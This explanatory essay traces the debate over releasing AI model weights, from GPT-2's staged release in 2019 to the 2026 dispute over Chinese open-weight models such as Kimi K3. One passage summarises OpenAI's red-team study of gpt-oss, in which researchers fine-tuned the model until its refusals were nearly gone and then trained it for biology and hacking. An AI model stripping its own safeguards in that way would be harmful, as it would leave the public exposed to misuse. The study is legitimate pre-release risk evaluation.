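# Arguments from 2015–2019 that returned in the debate over open-weight AI models

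## The two debates and the terms they use

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Since 2023, AI developers, researchers and governments have argued over whether companies should release their strongest models this way. In July 2026, White House officials weighed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A smaller group had already debated a similar question. That first debate began in December 2015, when a new research company called OpenAI promised to publish its work, and ran until November 2019, when OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, a text-generating model it had at first held back. Many arguments from the first debate returned in the second, in a few cases made by the same people.

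### Weights, downloads and services

A language model such as GPT or Claude is essentially an enormous collection of numbers, as Scientific American explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. These numbers are the model's weights, and they hold much of what it has learned. During training, an algorithm processes vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model can predict, and eventually write, text like a person's. Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, which in practice means its number of weights. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, nearly 1,900 times as many.

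Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model without repeating the training, which is by far the harder and more expensive part of building one. Deciding who may have the weights is therefore close to deciding who may have the model.

A closed model runs on its developer's computers. Customers send requests through an app or from a program and receive only the answers. Because every request passes through the developer's service, the developer can log, filter or refuse it, and can close the account of anyone who misuses the model. The developer can also switch the model off for everyone. This happened to Fable and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic, which went offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026 when the US government imposed export controls, as Axios recounted in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

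The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights publicly, and people who download them need no account or further permission. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Both sides in the 2026 dispute describe the resulting loss of control in much the same way, but they disagree about what follows from it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw weights after release. The companies that signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of such models, granted that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

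The distinction between downloading a model and using a service is less clear in practice. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), which is far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people who use a model this large will do so through a company that has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own machines, so that company, rather than Moonshot, sees their requests.

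"Open weight" also differs from "open source", although people on all sides confuse the two. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that an open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how its developer made it, while an open-weight release can leave the training data and development history undisclosed. Researchers and standards groups still dispute how much a developer must disclose for a model to count as open source. The weights may also come with conditions, as when Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required the largest commercial products to show the model's name on screen.

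### The first debate, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from its funders. In the founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, promising that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The founders favored openness mainly because they did not want control of AI to end up in one place.

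Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published the first long reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex. He argued that open publication would let the most careless developer in the world set the speed of AI research. He thought this especially dangerous if AI went through a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise from modest to superhuman ability that leaves little time to react. Bill Hibbard answered him in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, which defended a petition for open-source AI and against large secret projects.

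The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had shaped Alexander's view, gave the question its first academic treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, released in 2016 and published in a journal the next year. He thought openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Openness about source code and scientific results seemed good in the short run, but he worried that it could tighten competition around the time very advanced AI arrives. In August 2016 the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna proposed a compromise in *Clopen AI*, in which developers would share papers and data more readily than code, release only some parts of their code, and agree on joint guidelines.

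These writers discussed the release of research, data and code, while people now argue about the release of trained weights. Bostrom defined openness as promptly releasing source code and platforms and freely publishing algorithms and ideas. Krakovna listed papers, data and source code as technical information. The argument shifted to weights with GPT-2.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing over time. It acted on that expectation on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 was trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue almost any opening passage for a page or more, though with frequent lapses. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing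 messages. It therefore published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

By May the experiment had become a staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and stronger ones later, with a review between stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives the sequence and sizes of the versions. Older texts often give smaller sizes for the same versions because OpenAI initially miscounted the parameters and later corrected the numbers.

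| Date | Parameters | OpenAI's earlier figure | Other material in the same release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four versions; part of the training data |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 762 million | First edition of the report; a template agreement for sharing models privately |
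| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Updated report; a program for detecting GPT-2's output |

OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with four research partners, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Some signed a non-commercial agreement and received the model itself, and some could generate text through a secure connection. Meanwhile, teams elsewhere had built their own equivalents.

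Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last step to 5 November. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but could not be aware of every threat. Language models larger than the full GPT-2 had appeared since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give later developers a complete example of a staged release.

### The second debate, 2023 to 2026

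A company can lose control of a staged release halfway through. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In February 2023, Meta announced its language model LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted a download link on a public forum, and anyone could then get the model.

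Meta chose to release later versions openly. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, and said it matched the best closed models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Western attention turned to China's preference for open weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. These two models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI and Google both kept their strongest models closed.

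Some US officials were by then looking for ways to keep Chinese models out. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) lists four proposals from the previous year. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off US access without a licence. Security agencies considered issuing a public warning about Chinese developers. The White House considered an order requiring any US company that hosted a Chinese model to vouch for its security and be legally liable for a breach. The Commerce Department also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models. Other officials, who feared that regulation would stifle innovation, stopped all four.

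Kimi K3 revived the idea. Moonshot unveiled the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights before the end of the month. K3 was far cheaper than comparable American models. On Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but fell short of Anthropic's Fable 5. Government testers in the United States and Britain were less impressed with its skill at cyberattack and defence. In a conversation that the Council on Foreign Relations published, Chris McGuire said they had found it roughly six months behind US models. American businesses were already moving to cheaper models of this kind. Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of AI systems.

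Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that the administration publicly supported open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, that is, by training its own model on Fable's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, called ordinary distillation a vital part of open innovation but said covert distillation on an industrial scale was unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations.

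The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July. Its signatories asked Washington not to impose premature restrictions on open models. They argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier, and that defenders against cyberattack need models as capable as the attackers'. They defended distillation as a common technique and wanted targeted legal measures against its unlawful uses. Axios credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with organising the letter, while Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), credited Microsoft. The first version had 25 signatories, mostly technology companies and investors, and by 2 August there were 235. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, and Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign.

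Anthropic's absence drew accusations that it wanted the government to protect it from cheaper competitors. On 27 July, the day Moonshot posted K3's weights, Anthropic published a reply under Amodei's name, *Our position on open-weights models*. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop people who want to do harm, since such people are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

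The letter and Amodei's reply agree on more than the dispute around them suggests. Amodei agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, about competition in at least some uses, and about targeted measures against unlawful distillation. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to put in place.

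OpenAI and Anthropic had both pressed the administration for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to a later New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The report is in tension with Anthropic's denial but does not flatly contradict Amodei, who openly favours measures against Chinese developers and denies only that he wants a ban on open-weight models. According to the same report, senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models, then stepped back after protests from Silicon Valley.

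By mid-October, Washington still had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Three people told Reuters that in November the administration was considering a milder step that would require US companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, in the hope of discouraging that use without new restrictions (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

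### The people and arguments in both

Amodei links the two debates most directly. He and six others wrote the February 2019 announcement that OpenAI would withhold GPT-2, and he wrote Anthropic's reply seven years later. In July 2026, he and two of those co-authors, Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever, signed a separate letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. Greg Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's founding announcement, told reporters that month that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

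Some organisations also appear in both debates, though not always on the same side. OpenAI withheld a model in 2019 and signed the letter for open weights in 2026. Hugging Face, which now hosts a large share of the world's downloadable models, including K3, did the same. In May 2019 it published a chatbot demonstration but chose not to release the large GPT-2 model behind it, according to OpenAI.

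Seven arguments from the first debate return in the second:

- Holding a model back achieves little if someone else will soon build and release an equivalent.
- Even a short delay gives researchers, companies and the public time to prepare.
- Spreading AI widely keeps any single company or government from gaining too much power through it.
- Publication helps rivals catch up, and developers who feel rivals close behind them may cut back on safety work.
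- People who have to detect misuse, or defend against it, need access to the models themselves.
- A decision about a fairly harmless model matters mainly for the habits it sets before dangerous ones arrive.
- A company that warns about the dangers of releasing models may profit from the warning.

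## The argument that someone else will release it anyway

The simplest objection to withholding a model is that someone else will soon release one like it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Another group will build and release an equivalent model.
- It will do so soon.
- Its version will be no safer.
- Withholding therefore prevents little harm and gives up real benefits.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If no other group releases an equivalent, withholding the model prevents the harm. If a rival takes two years to release one, withholding delays the harm by two years. If the rival's version has better safeguards, withholding leaves the public with the safer of the two.

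Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is one-sided because it discounts only the harms of a release. If an equivalent model will arrive within months regardless, its benefits will too, so they have to be discounted in the same way. The release's own effects, good and bad, come only from making a model available earlier and from any differences between the two versions.

### GPT-2 and its replications

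OpenAI granted part of the argument on the day it announced GPT-2, writing that some researchers already had the technical ability to reproduce and publish its results. It claimed only that its decision would limit who could do so at first and give people more time to discuss the consequences. By May 2019, OpenAI judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the second-smallest version of GPT-2, and it listed the likelihood and timing of replication among its reasons for releasing that version.

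Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was by then well into an attempt to replicate the full GPT-2 model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the project had taken him about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. A Google programme for researchers provided the computing power, the expensive part, for free. Leahy had already published a model slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 then available from OpenAI. He announced that he would release the full-size model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

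Leahy changed his mind after talking to other researchers, more because of trust and publication norms than because of his model's power. The model had also turned out much weaker than he first believed. With OpenAI's help, he compared it with GPT-2 on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Addendum*, he reported that his model scored 43.8 against GPT-2's 18.7 on a set of Wikipedia articles, and 109.5 against 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could, but the paper left out some training details, and his guesses about them made his model perform much worse.

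Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, came much closer in August, although neither had worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They valued the computing time, which Google again supplied, at about $50,000. (By 2024 the smallest GPT-2 cost about $20 to train from scratch (Willison, 2024).) The group published its weights, arguing that many others could do the same and that large language models were the best available tools for countering text written by such models. It also published its training data, a collection of web pages that it built because OpenAI had kept its own private. The dataset outlasted the model, and four years later people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month (Brown University, *Four years later, AI language dataset created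 by Brown graduate students*, 2023).

The students built on releases from groups more cautious than they were. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, whose developers had held back its larger versions. They also used a text-encoding tool that OpenAI had released with the small GPT-2. A partial release can therefore help others reproduce what the developer withholds.

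Other groups could do it too. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face and the Grover team had also adopted staged release. The start-up AI21 Labs released its text generator only in a size that OpenAI and the Grover team had already made public. Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the original.

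OpenGPT-2 came out before the end of that month, and some researchers concluded that OpenAI's caution had been pointless. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who doubted that the staged release had been particularly useful, because the work was so easy to replicate. Gokaslan and Cohen's group made a stronger claim, that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to replicate. But in February OpenAI had said only that a delay would be useful even though some groups could reproduce the model, and the replications do not refute that.

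The critics were right about GPT-2 on the first two premises. One willing group was enough to make a comparable model public, about six months after the announcement. But most of the groups that OpenAI knew of could have published a full-size model and did not, and Leahy's attempt shows that having the hardware did not guarantee a good copy. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could replicate the results even if OpenAI did not release them.

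The third premise was hardly in dispute in 2019, because GPT-2 had no safeguards for a rival to leave out.

### Marginal risk

The 2019 argument was a forecast about what other groups would do. Once those groups have acted, a developer can instead ask how much its own model would add to what people can already get. OpenAI was reasoning this way by the end of the GPT-2 release. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model on a ten-point scale. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

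Participants in the later debate call this added danger marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) did much to popularise the term. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the danger of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Most of the paper's 25 authors came from universities and non-profit groups, though a few worked for organisations that release open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

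In disputes over biological weapons, one group of researchers found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others pointed out that the same information was already on the internet. Both findings can be true, so judging whether a model's release made an attack easier requires comparing the model with a search engine.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for judging any particular kind of misuse, and worked through two cases.

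| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexualised images of real people, made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know and of public figures |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed; one Telegram bot produced more than 100,000 images of women |
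| Describe the existing defences | Layers of security; rewards for people who report flaws | Social media platforms and a non-profit group take down known images |
| Look for evidence that open models add risk | The authors knew of no successful attack that used an open model in this way | Open models let non-experts make images of a specific person; several cases had already caused real harm |
| Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk | Defenders can run the same models on their own software | The models run on a phone or laptop, so limiting access is not feasible; acting against specially tailored models and their output is |
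| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not greatly shift the balance towards attackers | People will go on misusing the models already released, whatever safeguards later ones have |

They judged the marginal risk low for software and considerable for sexual images. So the framework does not always support release, although people who favour release cite it most often. The low rating depends heavily on the assumption in the last row, which Amodei contested two years later.

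Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger. Six left at least one step incomplete. The researchers said this did not make those studies wrong, but it meant that none of the six alone could show that open models had increased the risk to society. An incomplete study also cannot show that the marginal risk is small.

They also note that the framework offers no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. They add that it covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

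The US government adopted the idea within months. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered a report on models with widely available weights, to be prepared by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The agency received 332 public comments, and commenters who discussed marginal risk generally agreed that it was the right approach. They included Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies biological threats.

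NTIA made the test stricter. In *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of its report, it counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

- It is greater for models with open weights than for comparable closed models.
- It is greater for these large models than for smaller AI models or other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above what the weights already in circulation make possible.

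The last condition brings the 2019 argument into government policy. If an equivalent model is already public, restricting a new one achieves little, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. But NTIA wrote that, contrary to what many people conclude from this, the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another unsafe open model.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks, including the lag between closed and open models, and prepare to act if those risks grew. It acknowledged that researchers mostly study released models, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release.

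### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can get around that difficulty by running the comparison before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025 and reported the results that August.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly tested how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. They therefore retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models themselves, trying to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

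Their imagined attacker had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without noticeably damaging its other abilities. They then trained it for biology and for hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser, several collections of specialist questions, and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

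They compared the result with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which, in biology, a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a determined user might get from the public service.

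In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the other three. On four other tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit group SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3–5 points better than R1 with a browser. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, although on several tests the gap was small or within the margin of error.

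The hacking results were weaker. Training barely improved the model's scores, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, could complete a simulated attack on a small computer network without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. They said this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

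The researchers retrained gpt-oss for harm but tested the Chinese models more or less as released, an obvious flaw that the paper acknowledges. An attacker could retrain those models too, so the study probably understates what was already available and overstates what gpt-oss added. Because this bias works against OpenAI's conclusion, it makes the conclusion more credible. A more serious weakness is the use of o3 as a benchmark. A closed model with the same abilities is less dangerous, because its developer can still monitor for misuse and block users. The comparison with other open-weight models therefore matters most for the argument, and it shows that gpt-oss did add something.

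The study also bears on the premise that a rival's version will be no safer. People sometimes argue that a careful company should release its model before a careless one does, so that the public gets the version with better safeguards. If an attacker can remove refusals without damaging the model, those safeguards do little against serious attackers, though they may still protect ordinary users. OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering out hazardous material and halving the amount of text from some biological sources. Wallace and colleagues found no sign that the halving had made gpt-oss noticeably worse at biology than a comparable OpenAI model.

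### Ten laboratories and the unilateralist's curse

The reasoning so far takes the behaviour of other developers as given, so it leaves out the effect of all of them withholding the model. Suppose ten laboratories can each build the same model, and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If one laboratory rules out release, the chance falls only to 61%, but if all ten do, it falls to zero.

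The small drop from 65% to 61% understates how much restraint matters for a laboratory that is about to publish. If that laboratory goes ahead, the model will certainly be public. If it holds back, there is a 61% chance that one of the other nine will release the model. Its restraint therefore has a 39% chance of keeping the model from the public, at least for the period the example covers, so restraint can matter a good deal even when someone else will probably release the model.

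Believing the argument can also help make it true. Suppose all ten laboratories see the 61% figure and decide that restraint is futile, and the chance that each releases the model rises to 30%. The chance that at least one releases it is then 97%, and each can cite the other nine as proof that restraint was futile.

One group's releases can also help the next group build. The Brown students relied on code from more cautious developers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listed Chinese, French and Emirati developers among those releasing capable open models, but said it was unclear how far American releases had helped them. If those releases helped a lot, the foreign competition that an American company cites as its reason to release is partly a result of earlier American releases.

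The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied a harder version of this problem. In their version, several careful people who want only the common good can each take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on personal judgement, the group will take the action more often than it should. The three philosophers called this the unilateralist's curse.

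Suppose that releasing the model would do more harm than good, and that each of the ten laboratories studies the question honestly and gets the answer right 90% of the time. There is a 65% chance that at least one will wrongly conclude that release is safe and release the model. If the ten voted instead, and released only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistaken release would be about one in 7,000. The laboratories' judgement is no better when they vote, but without a vote the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, introduced the problem with a comparison to auctions, where the winner values the item most highly and so may well have paid too much.

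Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. In an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schubert (2022) listed several ways a group might do this. Its members could decide by a common procedure, discuss the matter before anyone acts, or defer to what the others believe or do. Leahy's decision in 2019 is a fair example of discussion working, since he announced his plan, invited objections and then dropped it. The Brown students had much the same information but released their model, so his restraint did not prevent a release.

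That does not show that the students were wrong. The curse makes release more likely, but this does damage only when release is bad. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, so the students may have given people a useful model sooner. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this point more generally, noting that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. People who acted against the consensus have often turned out to be right. The case for conformity is strongest where a mistake would be severe and irreversible. Releasing weights is always irreversible, but the severity of a mistake depends on the model.

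The example also assumes that the laboratories decide independently, but real laboratories read the same research, watch one another and sometimes follow one another's lead, as Hugging Face and the Grover team did in 2019. If the ten always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 10% instead of 65%. Norms and agreements work by making laboratories' decisions depend on one another. But they have to cover every group that can build the model, and by 2025 those groups included companies in China with their own commercial reasons to publish.

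### The rising baseline

Marginal risk has its own problem because each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose a government allows any release that raises some measure of risk by less than 5% over what is already public. Eighteen successive releases that each raise it by 4% would all pass, and together they would double the risk.

The GPT-2 scores show the effect on a small scale. The full model scored 0.19 points higher for credibility than the 774-million-parameter version and 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version. OpenAI used the smaller figure, which applied only because it had released the 774-million version less than three months earlier.

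Wallace and colleagues warned of the same thing at the end of the gpt-oss study. Developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, they wrote, because successive releases could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump. The open-weight models in their comparison date from mid-2025, a year before Kimi K3, and the baseline has risen a long way since. A company could now release a model far more capable than gpt-oss and still correctly say that it added little to what was available.

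Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that the weights already in circulation will stay there whether or not a developer takes the next small step, and that the developer is responsible only for what it adds. This is hard to fault when a single company is making a single decision. It is a poor answer for a government, or for an industry trying to agree on rules, because they can decide about the whole series of steps. The reply also depends on the next step being small whoever takes it. That treats other developers' choices as fixed, which is what caused the problem with the ten laboratories.

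A better reply is that defences improve too, which Kapoor and colleagues included in their fifth step. If software companies use new models to find and fix flaws in their own products, a given level of hacking ability may do less harm two years from now than it does today, and the total risk need not rise with the capabilities of public models. How much this helps depends on the field. Software companies can release a fix within days, but Amodei's point about slow defences in biology still applies.

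The most direct remedy is to combine the comparison with a limit that stays fixed whatever other companies release. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked both whether the model added much to what was already available and whether it came near the "High" level, and both answers favored release. A fixed limit is tested only when the answers conflict, as they would for a model that exceeds the limit but adds little to what a rival has already released.

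### When a rival releases first

A few months before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safeguard requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The statement appeared in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The framework is the set of rules OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs, and it includes a section headed "Marginal risk".

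OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, was among those who criticized the clause at the time (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

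The clause applies the 2019 argument to safeguards in general, for closed models as well as open ones. Part of the reasoning is sound. If a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, strict controls on OpenAI's version will inconvenience its customers without stopping many attackers, who can use the other model. But the condition about overall risk is also a marginal test, so it has the same problem with a rising baseline, because each adjustment may add little to a risk that somebody else has already raised.

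OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival, so the rival's safeguards limit how far OpenAI's own standards could fall. Scott Alexander had warned in 2015 that open publication would let the most careless developer set the speed of AI research. If several companies adopted clauses like this one, the most careless developer could also set the level of protection that the others had to exceed, and a company with no safeguards would set it very low. Protection would then depend mainly on OpenAI's judgement of whether an adjustment meaningfully increased the risk, and under the framework its own leadership makes the final decisions about safeguards.

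## The argument that delay buys time to prepare

Someone who wants to hold a model back can accept that an equivalent is coming and still think the months before it arrives are worth having. This was the main reply to the inevitability argument in 2019, and people make it again now. It has three premises:

- Withholding the model really does delay wide access to what it can do.
- Somebody uses the delay to prepare.
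- They can finish preparing before the delay ends.

Even a long delay does little good unless people use it to prepare, and a short one may not give them enough time, however hard they work.

### Nine months with GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it asked for time but planned little for that time beyond public discussion, which it promised to resume in six months. By May it had settled on staged release and early access for a few outside partners.

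A staged release uses each smaller model as a trial for the next one up. Because nobody can recall released weights, a bad result at one stage can only stop the later stages. The method also assumes that a smaller model is a good indication of what a larger one will do. That was roughly true of GPT-2, whose text became gradually more convincing as the model grew, but the smaller versions would have given no warning of an ability that appeared only in the largest.

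Of the four partners, Cornell tested credibility, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had fine-tuned the model. Agreeing terms took extensive negotiation, so Solaiman and colleagues suggested a system that would vet a partner once and then allow access to several models. They also warned that each added partner makes a leak more likely. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) added that outside testers may fear losing their early access if they publish unflattering results, and proposed a neutral board to choose who gets access.

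Most of what the partners learned was about the threat. The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it learned to reproduce each ideology fairly quickly. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to catch. In Cornell's research, readers who noticed errors in a GPT-2 news story often explained them away and believed the story anyway. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. After the February publicity, some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring would have missed most of what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

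The most concrete preparation was a program for detecting GPT-2's writing. In May, OpenAI's simple detector could distinguish the full model's unrestricted output from human writing with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. By November, a better detector reached about 95%, still far short of the 99.9% or more that OpenAI thought a working system would need.

The shortfall matters because people write most of what is online. Suppose a website checks 10,000 articles, of which a machine wrote 100, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It will catch 95 of the machine's articles but also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five in six flagged articles will be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would catch nearly all of the 100 and wrongly flag about ten.

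People did use the delay to prepare, but they did not finish. The delay was also effectively shorter than OpenAI's nine months, because the Brown students released an equivalent model after six. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, so three months between stages left little time for it. The misuse that OpenAI feared did not visibly occur, so we cannot tell from GPT-2 whether the preparation would have protected anyone.

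### Adaptation buffers

Later versions of the argument relied less on keeping a capability scarce. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urged more work on adaptation, meaning reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

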